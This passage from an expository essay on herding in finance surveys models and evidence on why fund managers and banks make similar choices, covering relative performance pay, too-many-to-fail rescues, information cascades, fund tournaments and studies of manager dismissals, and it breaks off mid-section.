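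In his 2005 speech, Rajan suggested requiring top investment managers to put part of their pay, say 10%, into the assets they manage, and to keep it there until a year after they leave. This gives a manager some reason to worry about a disaster after he collects his bonus, but the amount at stake is modest. After ten years on a steady salary, he would have invested about one year's pay, and a 60% loss would cost him about seven months' pay. Rajan himself pointed out that the managers of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that nearly collapsed in 1998, had a lot of their own money in it.

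After the 2008 financial crisis, governments mostly tried to limit bankers' pay. The European Union's 2013 rules capped variable pay at 100% of fixed pay, with some exceptions, and required banks to defer at least 40% of variable pay for three years or more. Israel capped bank chief executives' total pay at 35 times the lowest salary in the bank.

Albuquerque and colleagues argue that if a rule capped how much an executive's pay depends on her own firm's return, shareholders would undo much of the intended effect on systemic risk. Suppose a contract gives her 0.4 times her own firm's return minus 0.26 times the rival's, and the rule caps the first number at 0.2. The shareholders cut the second number to 0.13. The ratio is still 0.65, so she invests as before but works less hard. If she can borrow, she borrows more under the cap because her pay depends less on each dollar invested. Albuquerque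 and colleagues show that systemic risk then rises if the common projects are weakly correlated. They find the same for a cap on total pay.

These results are for simplified rules, whereas the European cap limits variable pay as a share of fixed pay. Albuquerque and colleagues couldn't derive that cap's precise effect, but they expect the same mechanism to operate. The results also assume that shareholders pay the executive no more than they need to keep her. If she is powerful enough to extract more, the shareholders may not offset the cap as fully.

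Rajan's proposal has a similar problem in this model. A manager with his own money in the fund has a larger stake in its return, but shareholders could increase the weight on rivals' results until the ratio returned to its original level. This would cancel the effect only for risks that his rivals share. If his fund alone held the hidden risk, he would still lose money when it failed.

Limiting the weight on rivals' results in executives' pay would address the cause directly. In the model without borrowing, this reduces both investment in the common project and systemic risk. With borrowing, its effect on total investment in the common project is unclear. Limiting borrowing reduces systemic risk, even though executives favour the common project as much as before. Some regulators have instead encouraged comparison with peers. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed that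 companies publish their executives' pay alongside their own shareholder returns and those of a peer group.

### When ranking rewards being different

The main objection to the pay argument is that ranking can also reward managers for being different. Suppose the manager choosing between his own idea and the peers' bet runs one of twenty funds, and the other nineteen hold the peers' bet. If only the best performer gets a bonus, he keeps his own idea, because it gives him a 51% chance of beating them all, while joining them means a tie for first place and a one-in-twenty chance of the bonus. If the investments are the same but there is no bonus and employers dismiss anyone who trails by more than 10 points, he joins the others, because his own idea carries a 35% chance of dismissal and joining carries none.

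Albuquerque and colleagues acknowledge earlier models in which some firms deliberately set themselves apart because their managers gain from outperforming peers but don't lose from trailing them. In another model they cite, managers make similar choices only if they strongly dislike risk.

The effect of ranking depends mainly on whether a manager loses more by trailing his peers than he gains by leading them, and on how cautious he is. His starting position also matters. A manager comfortably above the threshold for dismissal has reason to stay near the crowd, while one who expects to fall below it has little to lose by acting differently, like the weak managers in Zwiebel's model. Tournaments that reward standing out are common enough in fund management that neither copying nor standing out can be assumed to prevail in general.

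But rewarding managers for standing out doesn't necessarily protect an industry from a shared disaster. Rajan noted that insurance companies and pension funds had begun selling default guarantees like those described earlier. A manager might sell them because they weren't in his benchmark and would help him beat his peers. If many managers did this, they would all lose money in the same wave of defaults, even though each had been trying to be different.

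## The rescue argument: banks that fail together are saved together

The reputation and pay arguments both depend on someone comparing managers. Banks may have a reason to make similar choices even if nobody compares them, because a government that would let one bank fail may rescue many that fail together. This argument applies even to a banker who owns his bank and has no employer to impress.

### One failure or two

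In *Too many to fail*, Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007) set out the argument with a model of two banks. Each lends to one of two industries and gets either everything back or nothing. The government has insured the deposits, so it must repay depositors when a bank fails. A regulator can then sell the failed bank to the surviving one, sell it to outside investors, or repay the depositors with public money and let the owners keep running the bank.

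Suppose a failed bank is worth 10 to experienced bankers but only 6 to outsiders, who would manage its loans less well. If one bank fails, the regulator sells it to the surviving bank, which only has to match the outsiders' price of 6 and so gains 4.

If both banks fail, no banker is left to buy them, and selling to outsiders wastes 4 per bank. A rescue avoids that waste, but the regulator gives up the sale price of 6 and must quickly raise that much more public money. If each unit raised costs the economy 0.5, a rescue costs 3 per bank, which is less than the 4 wasted in a sale, so the regulator rescues both.

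Suppose each bank has a 10% chance of failing, whichever industry it chooses. Let *R* be the value of a rescue to a bank's owners, and *g* the gain from buying a failed rival.

| | Same industry | Different industries |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both banks fail | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that a given bank is the only survivor | 0% | 9% |
| Expected gain from rescues and purchases | 0.10*R* | 0.01*R* + 0.09*g* |

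The difference between the last two entries is 0.09 × (*g* − *R*), so the banks choose different industries only if *g* exceeds *R*. The chance of failure affects the size of the difference but not which choice is better. If the owners keep the whole of a rescued bank, *R* is 10 and *g* is 4, so both banks choose the same industry.

Banks that copy each other's lending also compete for the same borrowers and so earn less on each loan. But Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that banks can avoid much of this competition by sharing a large loan or taking the same bet on interest rates.

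### Why the regulator can't promise to let them fail

The regulator could make a rescue less attractive by taking shares in the rescued bank. If the government took more than 60%, *R* would fall below 4 and the banks would do better to differ. But in the model, owners with too small a stake make bad loans that benefit them personally. If they must keep at least half of the bank to prevent this, *R* can't fall below 5, which still exceeds *g*.

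The regulator could instead promise to sell both banks to outsiders if they failed together. If the banks believed this, they would choose different industries. One bank would then fail alone in 18% of cases, and each sale to the survivor would save the economy 3 in fiscal costs, or 0.54 on average. Keeping the promise would cost 2 more than a rescue in the 1% of cases when both failed, or 0.02 on average.

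The promise is worth making beforehand, but once both banks have failed, breaking it saves 2 and keeping it gains nothing. Bankers can work this out, so they don't believe the promise. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because the best policy to announce is not the best one to carry out later.

Acharya and Yorulmazer cite some evidence for this from a comparison of countries by Hoggarth, Jackson and Nier. Countries with explicit, unlimited protection for depositors were the most likely to have banking crises, and those with explicit but limited protection were the least likely. Countries with no scheme were the second most likely. Most of them brought in blanket guarantees once a crisis began, which bankers may well have expected.

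In the model, a large bank prefers to choose a different industry from a small one, because it can buy the small bank if that bank fails, and the regulator will rescue the large bank whether or not the small one survives. The small bank prefers to choose the same industry, because it can't afford to buy the large one and the regulator will rescue it only if both fail. Their preferences conflict, so each bank ends up choosing an industry at random.

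### A crowd of small banks

Chari and Phelan (2014), in *Too Correlated to Fail*, show that many small banks can end up in the same position. In their example, banks can lend to home buyers in New York or Florida. There is a 5% chance of a housing collapse in New York alone, a 5% chance of one in Florida alone, and a 90% chance of neither. A mortgage returns $1.50 per dollar lent, or nothing if the borrower defaults. Normally 10% of borrowers default, but 30% do in a state where housing collapses. If more than 25% of all mortgages default, the government covers all the defaulted ones. Otherwise it does nothing.

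If every bank divides its lending evenly between the states, at most 20% of mortgages fail and there is no rescue, so each bank has good reason to keep its lending divided.

If every other bank lends only in New York, a collapse there triggers a rescue. The rescue would also cover a bank that had split its lending between New York and Florida, so that bank gains nothing from its caution. If Florida collapses instead, there is no rescue, and the cautious bank earns $1.20 per dollar while the others earn $1.35. Caution costs it three-quarters of a cent per dollar on average, so it lends only in New York too.

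The rescue needn't make banks richer as a group. Chari and Phelan suggest that the government might fund it with a lump-sum tax on banks. If banks paid the whole cost, 45 cents per dollar lent, each would have $1.05 after a New York collapse, the same as without a rescue. Banks would be safer if they all divided their lending, but a bank that did so alone would still pay the tax.

The prospect of rescue makes this herd possible but doesn't create it. A collapse triggers a rescue only if more than three-quarters of all mortgages are in the affected state, so a bank that moved to New York before the others would take on more risk with no benefit. Something else has to bring the banks together first, such as a property boom or the motives described in the last two sections.

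Chari and Phelan mainly argue that limits on bank size would not prevent bailouts. If a government split a large bank into many small ones with the same mix of loans, the same collapse would threaten the same amount of lending, and the government would have the same reason to step in. They think regulators should test the banking system as a whole and ask whether each bank adds to the system's exposure, which is close to Borio's proposal.

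### Bad news about a rival

Banks may have a reason to herd even without any prospect of rescue. In the model in *Information Contagion and Bank Herding* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2008), all banks' loans depend partly on a common factor, such as the state of the economy. When one bank does badly, lenders take this as bad news about the common factor and charge the other bank more to borrow. The increase is smaller if the two banks' loans have more in common beyond that factor, so banks may herd to limit it.

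In the two-bank example, suppose this costs the survivor *c*. A bank that makes a different bet from the other has a 9% chance of surviving alone and paying *c*, whereas a bank that makes the same bet never survives alone. The banks now make different bets only if *g* exceeds *R* + *c*. Even if the regulator reduced *R* to zero, the banks would still herd if *c* exceeded *g*. The owners don't mind that herding makes joint failure more likely, because limited liability means they lose no more in a joint failure than if their bank had failed alone.

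### The last bank standing

The main force against herding in these models is the gain from outliving a rival, which may be worth more than a cheap purchase. *Last Bank Standing* (Perotti and Suarez, 2002) argues that when a healthy bank takes over a failed one, the survivors face less competition and earn higher profits. This gives each bank a reason to lend carefully, especially if its rivals are reckless. A 2001 version of the paper found that an industry that already has few banks is no safer and may even lend more speculatively. Only the prospect of a temporary gain after a rival's failure encourages caution. Perotti and Suarez studied caution rather than similarity, but a bank that shares its rivals' losses is unlikely to outlive them.

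The survivors also need money to buy failed banks. Acharya and Yorulmazer (2006), in *Cash-in-the-Market Pricing and Optimal Resolution of Bank Failures*, extend their model to many banks, where the survivors run short of funds as more banks fail. Suppose there are twenty banks and each survivor has 6 to spend. A failed bank is still worth 10 to a banker and 6 to an outsider.

| Banks that fail | Survivors' total funds | Price of a failed bank | Survivors' gain on each purchase |
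|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 78 | 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 72 | 9 | 1 |
| 9 | 66 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 60 | 6 | 4 |

When up to seven banks fail, competition among the survivors keeps the price at full value. Beyond seven failures, the price falls until more than ten banks fail and outsiders start to buy.

If twelve banks fail, the eight survivors can buy only eight of them. The regulator could rescue the other four, giving up 24 in sale proceeds, or lend the survivors 24 to buy all twelve at 6 each. Either way, the government is 24 worse off during the crisis, and bankers rather than outsiders end up running every bank. But under the rescue, each survivor gains 4 and the owners of the four rescued banks gain 5 each. Under the loan, each survivor gains 6 and the owners of failed banks get nothing.

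Acharya and Yorulmazer therefore favour helping the survivors. Their policy costs the same as a rescue once the crisis has come, but it rewards banks for having been different. They find that it discourages herding in a wider range of circumstances, though not all. If all twenty banks made the same bet and failed, there would be no survivors to help, and the regulator would again have to choose between outsiders and a rescue. The policy also leaves fewer, larger banks, so Perotti and Suarez suggest that regulators adjust how easily new banks can enter the market afterwards.

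### Do governments behave this way?

There is reasonably good evidence that governments treat failing banks more gently when other banks are weak. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks among them, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions acquired 32. Brown and Dinç estimated how the rate of government takeover or closure depended on the capital of the country's other banks, allowing for the possibility that a weak bank would find a buyer before the government acted.

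The rate was about 15 to 40% higher when the health of the other banks was at the 75th percentile than when it was at the 25th. The effect persisted after accounting for the bank's own condition and size, economic growth, inflation, banking crises, and lending by the International Monetary Fund.

They also found that the effect was stronger in countries with large budget deficits. This suggests that governments sometimes delay because they can't afford to clean up a bank, rather than because they think a rescue is worthwhile. Delay may also be worth less to the owners than the rescues in the models. In 34 of the 40 cases the government eventually took the bank over and ran it itself, so delay only let the owners keep control for longer. Brown and Dinç had no reliable data on less visible help, such as emergency loans, and they left open whether leniency leads banks to herd.

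Acharya and Yorulmazer summarise other studies with similar findings. Hoggarth, Reidhill and Sinclair examined 33 systemic banking crises between 1977 and 2002. When a single bank failed, authorities usually looked for a private buyer and left shareholders with the losses, but in systemic crises they very rarely liquidated banks. Kasa and Spiegel found that closures of American commercial banks between 1992 and 1997 depended on how a bank performed relative to the rest of the industry. If so, regulators were themselves using a form of relative performance evaluation.

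Share options give some evidence of what investors expected. A put option pays out if a share falls below a set price, so it insures against a crash. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) compared the cost of insuring American financial companies one by one with the cost of insuring an index of them all. Separate insurance costs more because it also pays out when one company crashes alone, but the difference should shrink when the companies' shares move together.

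During the 2007–2009 crisis the shares moved together much more closely, yet the difference grew. Between 2003 and 2007 it never exceeded 3.3 cents per dollar insured, but in March 2009 it reached 12.4 cents, so insuring the companies separately cost 69% more than insuring them together. Kelly and colleagues think investors expected the government to limit losses for the whole sector but not necessarily for each company. After announcements that made a rescue more likely, the difference grew by an average of 31% within five days, and after announcements that made one less likely, it shrank by 38%. Kelly and colleagues found no similar pattern when technology shares crashed just as badly between 2000 and 2002.

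These results show what investors expected once the crisis had begun, so they don't establish what bankers expected when they made their loans. The small difference before the crisis doesn't settle this either, because a guarantee against a crash that hardly anyone expects adds little to share prices, even if everyone believes the guarantee would be honoured.

### Telling the arguments apart

Acharya and Yorulmazer acknowledged in 2007 that there was no direct evidence linking lenient treatment to herding. They cited Jain and Gupta, who found that American regional banks followed 24 large banks in lending to developing countries before the debt crisis of 1982–84. This fits the prediction that small banks copy large ones. But regional bankers might also have followed because they thought the large banks knew more, or that nobody would blame them for making the same mistake.

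Banks run by their owners would be a better test. A banker who owns his bank has no employer judging his ability and no contract tying his pay to his rivals' results, so the reputation and pay arguments predict less copying. Acharya and Yorulmazer predict more copying, because owners who must keep a large stake in a rescued bank gain more from the rescue.

Few mutual fund managers can expect a rescue, so if they copy one another as much as bankers do, the prospect of rescue can't be the main reason for the copying. If the rescue argument is right, a new law that made rescues less generous, and that bankers believed, should make their loans less alike, while fund managers should copy one another as much as before. Bankers who hope for a rescue have reason to copy only risks large enough to bring down a bank, whereas those protecting their reputations might also copy smaller decisions that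 others can see.

A bank's capital might matter too, because a rescue is worth more to banks that are close to failing. Luengnaruemitchai and Wilcox found that between 1976 and 2001 American banks' exposures to the market were more alike when banks were short of capital. They interpreted this as banks seeking safety in similarity. But banks that are short of capital may also cut back on the same risky loans because they are all in the same trouble.

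## The sceptics' argument: similar choices without copying

Sceptics extend this doubt about undercapitalised banks to most of the behaviour that the reputation, pay and rescue arguments are meant to explain. They think managers may make similar choices without any fear of standing out.

### The same news

Devenow and Welch (1996), in *Rational herding in financial economics*, admit that herding is hard to define. They reserve the word for behaviour that can lead a whole population into systematic error, so as to exclude common reactions to the same news. This definition is hard to apply, because an observer would have to know what the best choice was, given everyone's combined information. Hirshleifer and Teoh (2001), in *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets*, instead ask whether people behaved alike because they interacted or because of an outside cause.

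Fund managers can make nearly unanimous choices without copying one another if they all respond to the same news. Suppose each manager judges a share by adding what the public news implies to what his own research implies, and buys if the total is positive. Both parts average zero, but the news has a standard deviation of 2 and the research only 1. Two managers will then make the same choice about 80% of the time, even if neither knows what the other is doing. When the news is one standard deviation better than average, about 98% of managers buy. Someone who saw only the trades could easily mistake this for copying.

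The crowd turning out to be wrong doesn't prove much, either. Hirshleifer and Teoh complain that practitioners and journalists are too quick to infer irrational herding from episodes such as the overpricing of American technology shares in the late 1990s. Investors who use their information well will still make mistakes, and researchers may have missed the information those investors were using.

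People can also act together because they follow the same rule. Portfolio insurance, for example, is meant to limit losses by selling shares as prices fall. Devenow and Welch cite models in which heavy use of it helps cause a crash. Each investor responds only to the price, but their sales push it down further, which triggers more sales.

Sometimes people have the same information because they chose to look for it in the same place. Devenow and Welch describe a model by Froot and colleagues in which traders must sell before an asset's true value becomes known. A trader who discovers something about a share that nobody else studies may be right and still earn nothing, because no other traders push the price towards its true value before he has to sell. He does better by studying the shares that other traders study. The traders therefore learn and miss the same things, although none of them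 is protecting a reputation or ignoring what he knows.

### Copying those who may know better

Information cascades can explain why people ignore their own evidence, which common information can't. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, by Banerjee (1992), gives the example of 100 people choosing between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone starts out thinking that restaurant A is 51% likely to be the better one. Each person also has an equally reliable private signal about which is better. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first.

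The first person goes to A. The second person infers that her signal favoured A, which cancels out his own signal for B, so he falls back on the prior 51% chance that A is better and also goes to A. He would have done so whatever his signal was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position. All 100 people eat at A, although their combined signals make it practically certain that B is better.

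Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades lead people to the wrong choice. In their basic model, people decide in turn whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be worthwhile or not. They see what earlier people did but not why, and anyone who is indifferent tosses a coin. Suppose each person's private signal is right 70% of the time and adopting is in fact worthwhile.

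| First two signals | Chance | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49% | Both adopt, and so does everyone after them |
| First right, second wrong | 21% | The second person tosses a coin, and either everyone adopts or the third person starts afresh |
| First wrong, second right | 21% | The second person tosses a coin, and either everyone rejects or the third person starts afresh |
| Both wrong | 9% | Both reject, and so does everyone after them |

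Two early wrong signals are therefore enough to lead everyone to the wrong choice. This happens to the first two people 9% of the time, and the coin tosses add another 10.5%, so there is a 19.5% chance that the first two people mislead everyone else. If their choices cancel out, the next two people face the same odds. About 25% of lines settle on the wrong choice and 75% on the right one. If 21 people pooled their signals and followed the majority, they would be right about 97% of the time.

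Everyone in the line behaves sensibly. If the first two people adopt, a third person with a bad signal should still estimate a 57% chance that adopting is worthwhile, so he adopts too. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from his choice, and the evidence is no stronger after a hundred adoptions than after two.

Banerjee calls the harm a "herd externality", because when someone ignores his own signal, the people who choose after him cannot learn from it. He points out that, unlike the managers in Scharfstein and Stein's model, the people in his have no employer to convince and keep the full return on their own choices. Patients waiting for a transplant have no careers at stake either, but *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), cites evidence that they turn down good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue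 did.

More expertise at the front of the line can make the whole line less accurate. If the first person's signals are right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%, the second person always defers to her, and so does everyone after him. The whole line is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. The 2021 review mentions that judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted in reverse order of seniority so that the junior judges could not simply follow their elders.

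Cascades can also lead people into a shared disaster. In the earlier example of an investment that earns 1 in 98% of cases and loses 40 in the rest, all the managers invested to protect their reputations. Suppose instead that people invest their own money, one after another, and that the disaster is coming. If the first person gets a good signal, he invests. Even a second person with a bad signal then puts the chance of disaster back at 2%, which is low enough to make investing worthwhile, so everybody invests from then on. If the first two people both get bad signals, everyone after them stays out. Across all possible sequences of signals, the line ends up investing about 45% of the time, so career concerns make the shared exposure more likely in this example, but it would often happen without them.

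Cascades tend not to form when prices adjust to each trade, as Avery and Zemsky showed. This matters less for the decisions that Devenow and Welch list as possible cascades, such as which risks an insurer covers, which research a company funds, or whether a bank writes down its loans. Cascades also require a choice between a few distinct options. If people can choose any amount, and each person's signal shifts the amount a little, later people can work out the signals from the amounts chosen. A bank that decides how much to lend on property reveals more than one that only decides whether to lend.

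Cascades are also fragile, because everyone knows how little evidence they rest on. Suppose a cascade of adoption has formed in the 70% example, and then one piece of bad public news arrives, no more reliable than one person's signal. A person whose own signal is also bad now puts the chance that adopting is worthwhile at 36%, so he rejects. People start acting on their own information again, even if a thousand people have already adopted.

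### Rewards for standing out

In another group of models, managers may not want to resemble one another. Clients take a high ranking as a sign of skill, so new money follows good results, as Rajan noted. In *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) found that American share funds in the top 5% of their category grew by nearly 12% the next year from new money alone. The increase was concentrated in the top fifth. Managers usually earn a percentage of the money they manage, so coming near the top is worth much more to them than coming slightly above the middle.

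Suppose one fund leads another by 5 points at mid-year, all the new money will go to the winner, and the leader's return for the rest of the year is certain. If the trailing manager's return over that period has a standard deviation of 5 points, she has a 16% chance of catching up. Raising the standard deviation to 15 points increases her chance to 37%. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) found that, among 334 growth funds between 1976 and 1991, those losing at mid-year increased their volatility later in the year by more than those winning.

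Chen and colleagues attribute differences in risk-taking to the leaders. In their model of three or more funds, the trailing managers always take as much risk as they can, so only the leader has a decision to make. Suppose she has two rivals who are tied, and their returns for the rest of the year have a standard deviation of 10 points. With a 2-point lead, she has a 34% chance of winning if she takes no more risk, because either rival might get lucky, and a 39% chance if she gambles as they do. With a 10-point lead, her chance is 71% if she takes no more risk and 63% if she gambles. So she should stop taking risks only when her lead is large.

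They tested this on 58,419 annual records of funds from 1999 to 2022, using daily returns. Funds in the top fifth at mid-year cut their annualised volatility by 0.42 points more than funds in the middle did. Each extra point of lead goes with a further cut of about 0.63 points, but few funds have large leads, so the effect is modest. A leading fund at the 95th percentile was only about 1.8 points further ahead than the median leader, which implies an extra cut of about 1.1 points for a fund with a typical volatility of around 20%.

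Contrary to the model's prediction, funds in the bottom fifth also cut their risk, by 0.34 points more than the middle group did. Chen and colleagues suggest these funds' managers may fear dismissal. Some of the reduction might also be a return to normal after a volatile half-year. But funds far ahead cut their risk more than funds equally far behind, which suggests at least part of the change was deliberate.

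In the model, results are measured against a benchmark, so a leader who stops taking risks in effect holds the benchmark. She moves closer to the crowd because she is winning, not because she wants to share blame. The trailing managers want risks that the leader doesn't share, because she could match any bet on a shared risk and keep her lead.

In *Strategic Asset Allocation in Money Management* (2011), Basak and Makarov add that a manager's behaviour depends on her rival's character as well as her own. When two cautious managers have similar results, they gamble in opposite directions. If one is well ahead, she usually shifts her investments towards those her rival would normally hold. This looks like copying, but she does it to protect her lead. Basak and Makarov expect such effects mainly in small groups, such as a few top funds competing for first place.

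Managers may also choose differently from one another to look able, as some did in the reputation argument. In *Herding over the career* (Avery and Chevalier, 1999), managers who know enough about their own ability do this more than they should. *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) makes a different prediction about age. A manager who wants to look like a fast learner exaggerates his own information at first, but later becomes too conservative and won't change his investments when new information arrives. He may then differ from other managers only because they have changed their investments.

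Talent can also be worth more if it is rare. In the earlier example where two smart managers always receive the same signal, suppose the second manager gains only if employers think he is smart and the first is not. The first has invested, and the second also has a good signal. If employers assume his choice follows his signal, they will on average put the chance that he alone is smart at 20% if he invests and 24% if he declines. He therefore declines an investment that both managers have reason to think is good.

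Such behaviour can also make advice less useful. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*, published in 2003, finds that some decision makers refuse free advice and act alone. Advisers who care only about the outcome slant their recommendations because they expect decision makers to differ from them too often.

### A contest that keeps everyone in

The desire to win doesn't always lead managers to make different choices. *Fund Tournaments and Asset Bubbles* (Sato, 2016) describes managers who all hold an asset whose price keeps rising after its true value has stopped. They notice this one after another, and none knows whether he is early or late to notice. The price collapses once enough managers have sold. A manager who sells early gives up further gains, and one who sells too late is caught in the crash.

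After the crash, some managers lose clients according to their rank. Each keeps a share e^(−θγ) of his clients' money, where γ is the fraction of managers who did at least as well, and θ measures how harshly clients treat those below the top.

| Manager's rank | Money that stays if θ = 0.5 | Money that stays if θ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 100% | 100% |
| Middle | 78% | 8% |
| Bottom | 61% | 0.7% |
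| Even chance of top or bottom | 80% on average | 50% on average |

A manager who sells early gets a middling rank. If θ is 5, that rank is almost as bad as coming last, so managers hold on and hope to sell just before the crash. If θ is 0.5, the gamble barely improves on the middle rank, and a manager caught in the crash also loses money on the asset. Managers who worry about their rank may then sell sooner than those who don't. Sato finds that a close contest can prolong the bubble, while a wide gap between managers can shorten it, because the leaders protect their position and the others give up.

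Managers in this model cannot see one another's trades, so they can't copy them. Yet they all hold the same overpriced asset, each hoping to outlast the rest, and most of them may still hold it when it crashes. To an observer, they would look like a timid herd. The model doesn't explain how the bubble began. It is also hard to test without an independent measure of θ, because rivalry in the model can either prolong or shorten a bubble.

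### Where the arguments disagree

All of these arguments can explain similar investments, but they differ on who should copy, when, and what should happen after a shared loss.

| Explanation | Who makes similar choices | When | After a shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Managers unsure of their ability, whose reasoning outsiders can't check | When their own evidence conflicts with peers' visible choices | Most keep their jobs and go on copying, perhaps in another asset |
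| Pay | Cautious managers paid against the peer average, even if everyone knows their ability | When contracts put more weight on peers' results | Relative pay hardly changes, so similarity lasts until contracts do |
| Rescue | Banks that expect help only if others fail too, including banks run by their owners | When the risk could ruin a bank and the help is credible | Similarity persists after a rescue and falls if governments refuse one |
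| Common information | Anyone with the same sources, even people who can't see one another | When news arrives | Everyone revises at once, in the same direction |
| Information cascade | People with weak evidence who see others' choices but not their reasons | When prices are slow to adjust and options are few | People return to their own evidence, and a new cascade may form |
| Contest for top rank | Managers in a close race, and leaders protecting a large lead | Late in the year, or while a bubble lasts | Money goes to whoever lost least, and the next contest begins |

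Private investors, who invest their own money, provide a test like that of owner-run banks, except that they have no prospect of rescue. Common information and cascades affect them as much as anyone, so if professional managers make more similar choices than private investors with equally good information, careers or contracts are probably part of the reason.

Publishing the reasons behind choices would be another test of why those choices are similar. Cascades should largely disappear, because later people could combine the evidence behind earlier choices. Reputational copying should weaken only if outsiders can also judge the reasoning of the person who is tempted to copy. If people choose alike because they have the same information, publishing reasons might make their choices even more alike.

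Managers' behaviour after a loss is harder to interpret. A cascade should break quickly, because the loss is public evidence and a little such evidence is enough to break one. But managers who copy to protect their reputations would also leave a failed investment if the first to leave were people whose choices others follow. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether managers later moved together into something new despite their own evidence against it.

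*Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, by Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998), reports that older analysts depart further from the consensus than younger ones and tend to forecast earlier. That fits the reputation argument, because employers know least about young analysts. But a cascade would produce the same pattern if older analysts had better information, since they would learn less by waiting to see others' forecasts.

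## Do managers judged against peers copy one another?

Young analysts might stay near the consensus because older analysts know more, but that wouldn't explain why an employer would dismiss a young analyst for departing from it. Evidence about who loses their job, and why, is therefore a better test of career concerns than evidence that people make similar choices.

### Which fund managers lose their jobs

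In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1999) followed 453 people who were each the sole manager of an American growth or growth-and-income fund at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. Counting each manager once per fund and year gave 1,320 observations. In 242 of these, the manager no longer ran the fund alone a year later. Chevalier and Ellison counted 38 of the 242 as promotions because the manager was now running more money. They counted the other 204, or 15.5% of all observations, as terminations because the manager was either running less money (106) or no longer in the fund database (98).

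Some of these managers surely left by choice, but retirements and moves to better jobs probably explain few of the cases. Only four of the 98 who vanished were over 60, and the 98 as a group had the worst returns.

Poor returns raised the risk of job loss most for young managers. A manager of average age, about 44, who did 10 percentage points worse than the average manager was about 7 points more likely to lose the job. For a manager ten years younger, the same shortfall raised the chance by 14 points. This fits Holmstrom's view that career concerns are strongest for the young.

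Among managers under 45, each point by which a fund trailed the market also added about 1.7 points to the chance of termination, while each point above the market removed only about 0.3. If a young manager takes a gamble that is equally likely to put her 5 points ahead of the market or 5 points behind, her chance of termination falls by 1.6 points if she wins and rises by 8.6 if she loses, an average increase of 3.5 points. For older managers, such a gamble made almost no difference on average. These estimates compare funds with the market, so they give young managers a reason to stay near the market index, which may not be where their peers are.

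Chevalier and Ellison then asked whether employers also punish managers for unusual portfolios, after accounting for returns. They measured how much each fund's split of money among ten industry sectors differed from the average for funds of its type. The average fund was about as unusual as one that copied the typical portfolio and then moved 14% of its money from one sector to another. They made similar comparisons for each fund's sensitivity to the market and for its own risk, meaning the ups and downs that the market doesn't explain.

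The table gives the change in the chance of termination, in percentage points, when a portfolio was one standard deviation more unusual. For sectors, one standard deviation is like moving another 8% of the money.

| Manager | Unusual sectors | Unusual level of own risk | Unusual sensitivity to the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 35, trailed the market | +4.5 | +5.5 | +3.2 |
| Aged 35, beat the market | +2.0 | +1.0 | −1.6 |
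| Aged 45, trailed the market | +2.7 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| Aged 45, beat the market | +0.4 | −2.2 | −1.9 |

Only three of these figures (4.5, 5.5 and 2.7) are clearly different from zero, and all three concern managers who trailed the market. Of two 35-year-olds with equally poor returns, the one with the more unconventional portfolio was more likely to leave the job. This is close to what Keynes said about how committees treat unconventional failure, but the figures don't show that unconventional success hurt anyone.

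Younger managers held more conventional portfolios. In a slightly larger sample that included 1995, a manager ten years younger than average was 11% closer to the typical sector mix, 12% closer to the typical level of fund-specific risk and 11% closer to the typical sensitivity to the market. These differences are modest. If the average manager departs from the typical sector mix by the equivalent of moving 14% of the fund's money from one sector to another, the younger manager departs by a little under 13%. Age, fund size, fund type and the year together explained only 8 to 10% of the variation in how unusual portfolios were.

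The chance of promotion gave managers some reason to differ from their peers. A 35-year-old who beat the market with unusual sectors was about 2 percentage points more likely to be promoted. If she was equally likely to beat the market or trail it, the unusual sectors added about 3.3 percentage points to her chance of termination and 0.9 to her chance of promotion. The 0.9 estimate is shaky because the data include only 38 promotions.

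Shared news can't easily explain the difference between young and old, because both ran the same types of fund in the same years. An information cascade could explain why young managers followed others, but not why employers punished those who didn't. Chevalier and Ellison's results still leave room for several other explanations:

- **Broken promises.** A company that sells a "growth" fund has promised a style of investing. Jeff Vinik left Fidelity's Magellan fund in 1996 after the press criticised his heavy bet on technology shares and his later move into cash and bonds. He had beaten 80% of growth funds in 1995, and *The New York Times* thought that how he invested, more than his returns, had got him into trouble.
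- **Pleasing clients.** Replacing a manager with poor returns seemed to halve the resulting loss of clients' money. A company might do this even if it thought the manager had only been unlucky.
- **Tighter limits.** Companies may simply give young managers less freedom, in which case the young would look conventional without having chosen to be.

Chevalier and Ellison point out that a manager's incentives are the same whatever his employer's reason for punishing dissent. The reason does matter for Scharfstein and Stein's theory, in which employers punish dissent because they take it as evidence of low ability.

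Later work on American fund managers' pay supports the idea that clients matter most. Cen, Dou and colleagues found that money flowing in and out of a fund strongly affected its manager's career, whereas performance itself did not. Large outflows made a manager 4 percentage points more likely to change jobs at a substantial loss of income. Flows shared by many funds affected managers' base salaries, while flows particular to one fund affected their bonuses. So managers don't entirely escape a shared loss if it makes clients withdraw money from the whole industry.

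### Following last quarter's crowd

Chevalier and Ellison measured how similar portfolios were in the same year, which can't show who moved first. In *Does Herding Behavior Reveal Skill* (2018), Jiang and Verardo tested whether funds followed others, using 2,255 actively managed American share funds from 1990 to 2009. For each fund and quarter, they checked whether the fund bought more of the shares that institutional investors as a group had bought the quarter before.

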